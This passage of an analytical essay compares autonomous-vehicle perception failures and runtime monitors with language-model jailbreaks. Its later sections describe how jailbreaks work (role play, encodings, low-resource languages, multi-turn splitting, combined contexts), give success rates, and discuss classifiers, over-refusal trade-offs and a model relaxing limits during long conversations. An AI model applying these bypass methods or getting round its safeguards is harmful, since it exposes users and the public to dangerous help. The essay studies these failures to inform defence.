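When a sticker makes a car misread a sign, the standard that applies depends on why someone put the sticker there, even though the car sees the same sign either way. The failure falls under ISO 21448 if the sticker was meant as decoration, and under ISO/SAE 21434, as a threat, if it was meant to fool cars.

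A careful manufacturer could include such attacks in its analysis under the second standard. But the standard's methods suit intrusions better, because they examine what would happen if an attacker stole, altered or blocked something in the car's systems. Lidar spoofing fits fairly well, since false signals enter through a sensor. Attacks that use a sticker, a bin or a lawful lane change fit less well, because the camera works, the data are accurate and nobody has touched the software. A security team may see such a case as a weakness in perception, while a safety team sees it as an attack, so each can reasonably expect the other to deal with it.

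The standards also treat likelihood differently. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer can argue that a dangerous situation is rare enough in ordinary traffic for the remaining risk to be acceptable. That argument fails once an opponent can cause the situation on purpose. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the manufacturer rates how feasible an attack is, which is a better measure here. Moving a bin takes no skill or special equipment, although finding out where to put it may take a long search in a simulator.

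Testing may have the same gap. Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks in *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*, a report that the US Department of Transportation helped fund. They write that developers run many simulated tests but, as far as they know, none that include malicious physical interactions, such as hostile manoeuvres. Companies keep much of their testing private, so some may do more than outsiders know. The researchers recommend considering such attacks throughout a vehicle's development.

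Outsiders could do some of this testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) used a dummy vehicle to put a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ into conflicts with other traffic at Mcity, a closed test track in Michigan. Because resources were limited, the trial aimed only to show that the method works on real cars. It tested safety in difficult traffic, and the dummy vehicle's manoeuvres were not chosen to find the Tesla's weak point. A security test could use the same track and dummy, but the testers would choose each manoeuvre based on how the car had handled the last one.

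## Can a system that notices its limits stop safely?

Testing can't cover every arrangement of bins or every lawful manoeuvre, so developers also build in a runtime monitor. In a driverless car it works roughly like this:

1. The monitor measures something. It may compare speed, weather and map position with the written operational design domain (ODD), or score each camera image for how closely it resembles the training data.
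2. It compares the result with a threshold that the developers chose.
3. If the result is acceptable, the car carries on. If not, the car restricts what it does, hands over to a person, or stops.
4. After a stop, the car waits until a self-check or a person confirms that the cause has gone.

The two kinds of measurement can give different results, since a car can be on an approved road in approved weather while its camera captures something quite unlike the training images.

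Engineers call the stop in step 3 a *minimal risk condition*. SAE defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The driving that gets the car there is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for one, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and passengers who interfere with the car.

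"Minimal risk" means the least risky option available, which may still be dangerous. Brettin and other researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. They concluded that braking this way could be unsafe. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes an alternative to stopping, in which monitors detect an approaching limit and reduce what the car does before driving becomes unsafe. For example, a car that slows down in freezing weather may not need to stop.

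### When the monitor misses the problem

If the monitor doesn't detect that the car has left its envelope, the car keeps driving normally and nobody gets a warning. This seems to have happened with Waymo cars at closed freeway lanes in 2026. A San Francisco passenger said that in May his car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

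The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. California barred the cars from its freeways, and days later Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, and one concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

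Nobody put those cones out to fool a car. It isn't clear whether the software failed to detect them or detected them and misinterpreted them. Either way, a monitor that relies on the same software to interpret the road is likely to repeat its mistakes.

### A guarantee for systems that can refuse

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) is a theoretical study of whether a system could avoid such errors by refusing to answer when it should. A learner trains a classifier on n labelled examples. An opponent who knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm then chooses n test inputs of any kind. The learner sees all these inputs, without the correct answers, before deciding which to classify and which to refuse.

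The algorithm searches for a second rule that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It refuses to classify the inputs where the two disagree, then repeats the search until it finds no such rule. Suppose the Squad X detector had learned that upright moving shapes are people. A rule that counts any human-sized moving shape as a person would fit the training examples equally well. The two rules disagree about people doing somersaults, so the algorithm would refuse to classify those inputs if the test batch contained enough of them.

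The search keeps errors low because the correct rule is one of the candidates. If the classifier were still wrong about many accepted inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs while agreeing with it on all the training examples, so the search would have continued. The algorithm also never refuses a training example, so it rarely refuses new inputs of the same kind.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the system gets wrong and the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses are each at most

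ε = √((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the candidate rules are. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules that weigh nine measurements and compare the total with a cut-off have d = 10. With 100,000 training examples, 100,000 test inputs and δ = 0.05, ε is about 6 per cent. With ten million of each, ε falls to about 0.7 per cent.

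This result is strong because it holds however strange the test inputs are. But a 6 per cent error rate on 100,000 inputs still allows 6,000 mistakes, and an intruder may need only one. The bound is also useless for most large neural networks, because their VC dimension is generally so high that ε exceeds 100 per cent.

The proof also depends on conditions that real systems may not meet:

- The correct answer for any given input must stay the same between training and use.
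- One of the candidate rules must be exactly right. If the best rule is wrong 1 per cent of the time, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below the square root of 0.01, or 10 per cent, give or take a constant factor. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), which offers a faster algorithm, restates this limit.
- The learner must see the unlabelled test inputs before it decides what to refuse. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved this to be necessary.

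The last condition is the hardest for a car to meet. An opponent who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can repeat it, and each copy may look normal by itself because the pattern is visible only in the whole batch. A website can check a day's uploads together, but a car has to react to each scene within a fraction of a second. At best, its developers could look for suspicious clusters in the fleet's recordings that evening.

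Driving adds another difficulty, because each action changes what the car sees next. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the theory to systems that act step by step and need to learn when to hand over to an expert.

### What the guarantee costs in refusals

The formula limits refusals only for ordinary inputs. Across all test inputs, the limit is ε plus the share that the opponent has changed. If ε is 6 per cent and the opponent changes 30 per cent of the inputs, the system may refuse up to 36 per cent of them. The system may refuse every input if the opponent changes them all.

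Refusing to classify an input is often acceptable for a website that screens images. The site can refuse the attacker's pictures, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved a limit on how many unaltered pictures from other people their algorithm would also refuse. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, they trained a classifier on lower-case letters and then mixed in capitals. Most of the letters that a variant of their algorithm refused were capitals, and it classified the letters it accepted accurately.

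When a car rejects an input, however, it is rejecting its view of the road ahead, so a system could fully meet the guarantee and still be easy to immobilise.

### Why no detector works everywhere

Most practical monitors can't wait for a batch of test inputs. They train only on familiar examples and then have to flag any unfamiliar input that arrives. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when an algorithm can learn to do this. In their setting, an unfamiliar input belongs to a category missing from the training data, such as a Chinese road sign shown to a model trained on European ones.

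The 2022 paper "Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every case. One obstacle is overlap, in which familiar and unfamiliar objects produce the same sensor reading, as wooden decoys and real Shahed drones may do on radar. Even without overlap, one standard type of neural network can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this is little practical help.

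A system can learn to detect unfamiliar images when they clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. They note that detectors work reasonably well in practice, despite the very pessimistic earlier theory.

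The negative results matter more when there is an opponent. A detector trained on photographs of roads should easily flag an X-ray, but an opponent would choose something closer to those photographs, such as a truck with stripes. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

An opponent who knows how a detector works can also look for inputs that get past it. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the proposed methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. Detectors have changed a lot since then, so the study is weak evidence about any particular one in use today. But a learned detector still has its own validated envelope, and an opponent can look for conditions in which both the detector and the model fail. If a monitor checks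 against an independent source of information, such as a motion sensor, the opponent has to fool that source too.

### Where to set the threshold

Even without an adversary, developers have to choose between stopping the system needlessly and failing to notice when it has gone past its tested limits. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips a day and 100 of them go past those limits. The detection rates in this table are invented.

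| Threshold | Ordinary trips wrongly stopped | Needless stops a day | Departures caught | Departures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 5 |
| Medium | 0.1% | about 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Loose | 0.01% | about 10 | 50 | 50 |

Tightening the threshold from loose to medium catches 30 more departures but causes 90 more needless stops, or three for each additional departure caught. Going from medium to strict catches only 15 more departures and causes another 900 needless stops, or 60 for each. The strict setting therefore makes sense only if missing a departure is at least 60 times as bad as stopping needlessly. That may not be true on a freeway, where a needless stop can itself cause a crash.

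About 91 per cent of the strict monitor's stops would also be false alarms, because ordinary trips vastly outnumber real departures. Anyone who reviewed the stops might therefore no longer take them seriously.

Even limiting needless stops to 1 per cent of trips is hard. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 9,000 checks in a 15-minute trip. If the checks were independent, each could raise a false alarm only about once in 900,000 times. Neighbouring checks are far from independent, so the real requirement is looser, but developers still usually require several bad readings in a row before a monitor can stop a car.

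These rates are averages, so they no longer hold once an opponent chooses the conditions. Tightening the threshold makes it harder for the opponent to find conditions outside the tested limits that the system fails to detect, but it also gives the opponent more harmless scenes that will stop the car.

### Planners that stopped for cardboard boxes

Driving software can be too cautious even when it perceives the road correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, a paper for the NDSS security conference, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested three planners from the open-source driving programs Apollo and Autoware. Their simulated scenes contained ordinary objects and other road users, placed so that, under normal driving rules, they should not have affected the car's decision. A search program then varied the scenes, without simply blocking the road, until a planner gave up something it should have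 done.

The search found nine previously unknown flaws, with at least one in every planner. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. In simulated case studies, cars stopped permanently on an empty road or in front of an empty intersection because of cardboard boxes or parked bikes that were entirely off the road. In another simulation, a car gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was not going to change lanes.

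A monitor looking for unfamiliar images would not have helped, because boxes and bikes are familiar and the flaws came from how the planners used correct information about them. Wan and colleagues expect commercial software to be cautious too, since one fatal crash can ruin a company. But they tested only open-source planners and used the planners' code to guide the search, so the results don't show how many such flaws a commercial car has.

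### Cones in San Francisco and Denver

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel published a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable a driverless car. According to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023), the group said the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and it wanted to influence a state vote on letting Waymo and Cruise expand. By August it had disabled cars dozens of times. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how each car switched on its flashing lights and stayed put until somebody removed the cone.

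Mission Local, which followed the group one night, reported that company crews could arrive within ten minutes. Cruise told Taylor that the protests had little effect on its fleet, which is plausible because the two companies had roughly 400 cars on the streets at night. Waymo called the protests vandalism, while the activists said they disabled only empty cars to avoid hurting anyone (KSL TV, *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*). The state commission voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

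Neither company told the broadcaster NPR, which produced KQED's report, why a cone had this effect. The cone may have blocked a sensor, or the software may have treated it as an obstacle directly ahead. Stopping was reasonable in either case, because a car shouldn't drive off with an unknown object on its bonnet. A human driver would have stopped too, but could have got out and taken the cone off.

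Traffic cones still stopped Waymo's cars more than three years later. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police believe one man has egged the cars about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the man blocks a car with his Toyota and then uses cones to hold it in place. Any human driver would stop for a Toyota blocking the way, but most would drive around or over a cone to escape.

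The Denver district attorney's office said it didn't believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage, though officials are still looking into it. Waymo says it had to take cars out of service and pay for cleaning. That same autumn, other Waymos drove into freeway lanes that were closed off with cones. Making the cars more wary of cones might help on the freeway, but it wouldn't stop the man in Denver and might help him.

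A forced stop is more serious when someone is inside the car. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that vandals attacked a Waymo and left its passenger helpless and in grave danger. A stop that minimises the risk of a crash can increase other risks, and a car that can't detect a threat to its passenger can't determine when it should keep moving.

### What remote operators can and can't do

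Companies rely on remote staff to get stranded cars moving. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or advice, but the car does the driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes over a wireless link. Either could help when a car has stopped for a harmless box at the roadside, because a person can see that the way is clear. Remote staff can't remove a cone from the bonnet.

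Remote help can also make things worse. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. It called a remote operator twice, which aggravated the problem, and a road crew eventually had to come. The trip took more than ten minutes longer than it should have.

Kröger and Brettin explain why such errors are likely. An operator may be responsible for several cars, have little to do for long periods, and then suddenly have to work out from incomplete data what has gone wrong and whether moving the car is riskier than leaving it there. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025) found in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* that remote drivers in Las Vegas controlled their cars better as they gained up to 600 kilometres of experience, and that detailed training on the local area worked better than other kinds.

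Rules meant to keep stopped cars from restarting too soon also help anyone who wants to delay them. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause has gone, and a 2024 international standard requires a person to be involved in every restart. If each of the strict monitor's 1,000 needless stops took an operator ten minutes, the company would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts to clear them. An opponent who forced many stops at once could create a queue even at a well-staffed company.

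The wireless link is another weak point. Brettin and colleagues consider a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and lets a remote operator guide it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can't control the car, and the car's own software is in conditions it was not designed for. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. They propose allowing remote operation only where a separate system on board can still bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. That would make losing the link less dangerous, but an opponent who disrupted the link could still make the car stop.

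## How do jailbreaks use contexts that safety training left out?

A language model usually stops safely by refusing to answer, and developers train their models to refuse requests for help with things like building weapons. Many jailbreaks get past that training by putting a request into a context that the training barely covered.

The Squad X Marines also moved into a context that training hadn't covered, and the detector could no longer detect them. A jailbroken model, by contrast, keeps its abilities in the new context, so it can still interpret the unusual request and answers it instead of refusing.

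### Two causes of jailbreaks

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and picks up languages, file formats and codes that nobody set out to teach it. Later stages use far fewer examples to teach it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced many jailbreaks to this difference. The models could follow instructions in kinds of input that the safety examples had probably never included, but their refusals did not extend to those inputs. The researchers called this mismatched generalization.

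Mismatched generalization happens in contexts where a model can understand and carry out a request but its refusals don't work. Refusals often work in some contexts that the safety examples didn't include. But Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that no set of safety examples can feasibly cover everything in the pretraining text. The model's behaviour in the uncovered part is unpredictable.

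The other cause that Wei and colleagues identified, *competing objectives*, can arise in ordinary contexts. A model learns to produce plausible text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and someone can word a request in plain English so that refusing conflicts with the other two objectives. Many early jailbreaks did this by asking the model to play a character, and testing more languages or formats would not have revealed the problem.

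The two causes trended in opposite directions in the models of early 2023. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and presented them in different ways. The table shows how often each model complied.

| How the request was presented | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| In a popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
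| In a standard text encoding | 3% | 34% | 38% |

Role play worked less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, as one would expect given GPT-4's extra safety training. The encoding worked better on GPT-4, which could read it but whose refusals didn't cover encoded requests. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read the encoding and gave unclear replies 91 per cent of the time.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and none of the role-play attacks worked on it. It even refused a harmless request worded the same way. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks worked on Claude, and at least one worked on GPT-4.

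The researchers couldn't see the companies' training data, so they inferred the causes by looking at which attacks succeeded. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, in which the safety training included a kind of request but had too few examples to make refusals reliable. The rare European road sign was a similar case. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the developers had included too few examples of a context or none at all.

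### GPT-4 in 12 languages

Languages are the easiest neglected context to study, because researchers can translate the same requests into many languages and compare the results. In 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested GPT-4's safety mostly in English. Later that year, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) measured how well GPT-4's refusals worked in other languages for their paper *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, where "low-resource" means having little data for training models. They machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and judged by hand whether GPT-4 engaged with each one.

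| Languages | Success rate in each language | At least one of the four worked |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | not applicable |
| High-resource (Chinese, Arabic, Italian, Hindi) | 1–7% | 11% |
| Medium-resource (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew) | 2–13% | 22% |
| Low-resource (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani) | 16–53% | 79% |

Later papers often quote the 79 per cent success rate from "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4" without explaining that it counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four languages. That is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but the English figure allows only one attempt. The fairest comparison with English is the rate for Zulu, 53 per cent, which was the highest for any single language.

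If failures in the four languages had been independent, at least one translation would have worked for 84 per cent of requests. The actual combined figure was close to that, so the safeguards failed on largely different requests in each language, and fixing Zulu alone would have left most of the other failures in place.

Yong and colleagues also tried the text encoding from the earlier study, and it worked on only 0.2 per cent of requests. They suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against it. The comparison with the earlier study's 34 per cent is rough because the two studies used different requests, but the June 2023 version of GPT-4 seems to have had almost complete protection against this known attack and very little against requests in low-resource languages.

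### Plain requests and adversarial prompts in later models

By 2025, some models refused harmful requests about equally reliably in every language researchers tried. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, which they classed as low-resource. The table gives the share of unsafe replies to 200 harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

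| Model | English | Worst of the ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 2% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 11.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 13.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6% | 54% |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size.)

The newer test also used the 520 requests from the GPT-4 study. In Bengali, GPT-4 engaged with 13 per cent of them in 2023, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave unsafe replies to 0.8 per cent. People judged the older replies and a language model judged the newer ones, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. However, the newer test included none of the four low-resource languages from the 2023 study.

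The results changed when the researchers added adversarial prompts, which are worded to stop a model from refusing. With one published type of adversarial prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe replies in English. In Turkish, it gave unsafe replies to 5 per cent of plain requests but 44 per cent of requests with that type of prompt. A tester who used plain requests in many languages but adversarial prompts only in English would have found very few unsafe replies.

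The rate in Chinese was 45 per cent, so the weakness was not limited to languages with little data. In its English replies, Claude often pointed out that the prompt was meant to trick it, and Atil and colleagues suggest that this awareness made it so robust in English. The awareness seems to have carried over poorly to several other languages. The smaller models showed a different pattern. Adversarial prompts worked on the larger Qwen 99.5 per cent of the time in English but 71 per cent in Telugu, perhaps because Qwen understood the Telugu version less well.

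*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models, measuring the internal signal associated with refusal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of language and model, harmful requests produced less than 10 per cent of the signal they produced in English. Literal translations and versions adapted to local culture had very similar internal representations, which the paper takes as a sign that the models represented the ideas without connecting them to refusal. This is more direct evidence of mismatched generalization than Wei and colleagues had. But a weak signal doesn't show that a model gave a harmful answer, and outsiders can rarely examine the internals of the leading companies' models.

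Safety training also seems to be less effective in some languages than in others. *LSR* (2026), a set of tests for West African languages, cites a finding that one common form of safety training reduced harmful output by about 45 per cent in high-resource languages and 20 per cent in low-resource ones.

These gaps affect ordinary users too. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an earlier study found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones, even when users weren't seeking it. Someone asking for medical advice in Hausa may therefore get less protection than someone asking in English.

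### How useful are the answers?

A model that barely knows a language may not refuse a harmful request in it, but may not help much either. Yong and colleagues found that about two-thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Some were nonsense, and others only identified the language or translated the request. In one case, GPT-4 took a request for a hacking "script" to mean a script for a play. Harmful answers in low-resource languages were also less detailed than those from a role-play prompt in English.

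This limits the harm, but it also makes the tests harder to interpret. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) notes that when a model writes open-ended answers in a language it handles poorly, testers can mistake bad grammar for a safety failure. The paper avoids this by measuring which of several fixed answers the model assigns the highest probability, but that no longer shows what a user would receive.

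A model's poor skill in a language also protects against misuse only until the model improves. In tests by Atil and colleagues, the larger Qwen model gave unsafe replies less often than the smaller one in Bengali (15.5 per cent against 44.5) but more often in Swahili (39.5 per cent against 17). This may be because the smaller model's Swahili was too poor for many harmful answers to make sense. A developer who improves a model's Swahili without extending its safety training may therefore make it more dangerous.

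### Other neglected contexts

Researchers have found similar gaps in several other kinds of input:

- **Encodings:** Codes and ciphers become a risk once a model learns to read them, as GPT-4 did.
- **Long conversations:** A model may refuse a request made all at once but comply when the same content is spread over several messages.
- **Images:** Moving part of a written request into a picture can change whether a model refuses it.
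- **Unusual literary forms:** An attack using poems worked on about one request in eight for both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) proposes a single test for many of these jailbreaks. A mapping M pairs inputs that have the same meaning but different structures, such as a request in English and its Welsh translation. A system is *M-link safe* if a safe response to either input in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. In 2023, GPT-4 was not M-link safe for translation into Zulu.

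This definition doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which contexts are unusual. A tester can take any request that the model refuses, change only its structure, and see whether the model still refuses. But the tester has to think of the change, and a model that refuses a request when it is translated or split across a conversation can still comply when it is both translated and split.

### What has changed by 2026

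Leading developers now report refusal rates in several languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The harmful requests cover 16 policy areas. These results are for the underlying model without the extra protections that Anthropic uses in its products:

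| Setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access by software, no added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| Anthropic's chat site, with added safety instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

These figures combine all seven languages, so a weak result in one could go unnoticed. If the requests were evenly divided and every failure in the first row came from one language, the model would have failed on 37 per cent of harmful requests in that language. That seems unlikely, since *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences among the same seven languages. A bigger limitation is that all seven have at least tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text, so good results in Russian and Hindi are weak evidence of how the model would perform in Zulu or Hmong.

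Fable 5.1 remains weaker in long conversations. It responded safely to 99.3 per cent of single messages about suicide and self-harm without added instructions, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60 per cent of longer conversations, give or take 14 points. A conversation fails if any reply does, which explains some of the drop, but if ten replies each had an independent 99.3 per cent chance of being safe, about 93 per cent of conversations would still pass. On the chat site, 94 per cent of conversations passed. The single-message and conversation results aren't directly comparable because the tests use different material and marking criteria. However, Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation.

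### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Many developers now supplement the model's own refusals with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check the model's inputs, outputs, or both. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers that detect possible misuse in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent the main model from responding.

A classifier helps most when it doesn't share the model's weaknesses. Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of harmful requests in some language, and a classifier has a measured miss rate of 5 per cent. If that rate holds in this language and the two fail independently, 2 per cent of harmful requests get through. But the rate may come from tests in English. If the classifier misses half of the harmful requests in the other language, 20 per cent get through, even if the failures are still independent.

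Classifiers, too, are validated on a limited range of inputs and could fail outside it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that one publicly described classifier covers 17 languages and another 119, but that much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated from English. Those examples may leave out threats, insults or slang that don't exist in English. A classifier can also fail on anything the main model can read but the classifier can't. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for *safety-capability parity*, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

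Even a good classifier works only where its developer has turned it on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. The gap did not involve unusual language, and more thorough testing of the classifier would not have revealed it.

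The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that anyone who can download a model and change its internal numbers can remove its protections altogether. Classifiers on a company's servers can't protect a downloaded copy.

### How hard is it to find a jailbreak now?

The UK AI Security Institute has found that the best-protected systems take much more work to break. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as long to find a *universal jailbreak* for biological misuse in the better-protected model. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. The institute still found one in every system it tested, and the 40-fold increase applies only to that pair of models and to biological misuse.

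In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker using its automated tools to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results for chemical, biological and cyber attacks:

| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
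| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The strongest models cost at least 240 times as much to break as the weakest. The tools recombined known techniques, some from public forums, so the test mostly shows which developers had defended against those techniques. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

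Someone may still get a harmful answer from a model even if a universal jailbreak is expensive. In June, security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that someone had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions within days (*Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, 2026). According to Willison (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak that prompted a US government response as potentially narrow and non-universal. Both accounts are compatible with FAR.AI's result, because a narrow jailbreak may work on only a few requests. How serious such a jailbreak is depends on whether any of those requests are dangerous.

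Anthropic hired outside testers to probe Fable 5.1's cybersecurity protections. One team spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it did get a complete working attack with help from a weaker model.

### Would covering more contexts solve the problem?

Safety training that covers more contexts does close known gaps. The security company 0DIN keeps a collection of jailbreaks and tries them on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum, because testing ended early when Anthropic suspended access to the model, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, the trend agrees with the other evidence. 0DIN already knew about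 all of these jailbreaks, so the counts don't measure how many undiscovered ones remain.

One possible drawback is that models refuse more harmless requests. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested 12 South Asian languages and found that some models refused harmless requests too often in low-resource scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe output. The same prompt received consistent safety judgements across languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. If that means all 12 languages had to agree, the result would be about the same if each independently matched the usual judgement 84 per cent of the time, so the low figure doesn't show that the judgements were close to random.

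Classifiers involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than the classifiers for Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

Even a small increase in the rate of wrongful refusals can add up. On Anthropic's chat site, the added instructions reduced unsafe handling of harmful requests from 5.33 to 0.47 per cent and raised wrongful refusals from 0 to 0.34 per cent. If one in 1,000 requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, the instructions would prevent about 49 unsafe answers per million requests and cause about 3,400 wrongful refusals, or about 70 for each unsafe answer prevented. That many refusals may be acceptable for requests about biological weapons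 but not for questions about medication.

The more basic difficulty is that the list of contexts keeps growing. A model that learns to read images or a new cipher can receive harmful requests in that form, and each new form can combine with every existing one, so there are too many combinations to test. Developers don't have to train on all of them, because refusals generalize to some extent, but Claude Sonnet 4's results in Turkish show that two fairly well-covered contexts can combine into a poorly covered one.

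Making a model larger does not reliably extend its refusals to other languages. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version was almost nine times the size of the smaller one, but it gave unsafe replies in Telugu at nearly the same rate (49.5 per cent, compared with 50), although it did better in Bengali and Turkish. *State of Jailbreaks* attributes recent improvements in safeguards mainly to developers' effort and investment, which fits the large differences among the companies' models.

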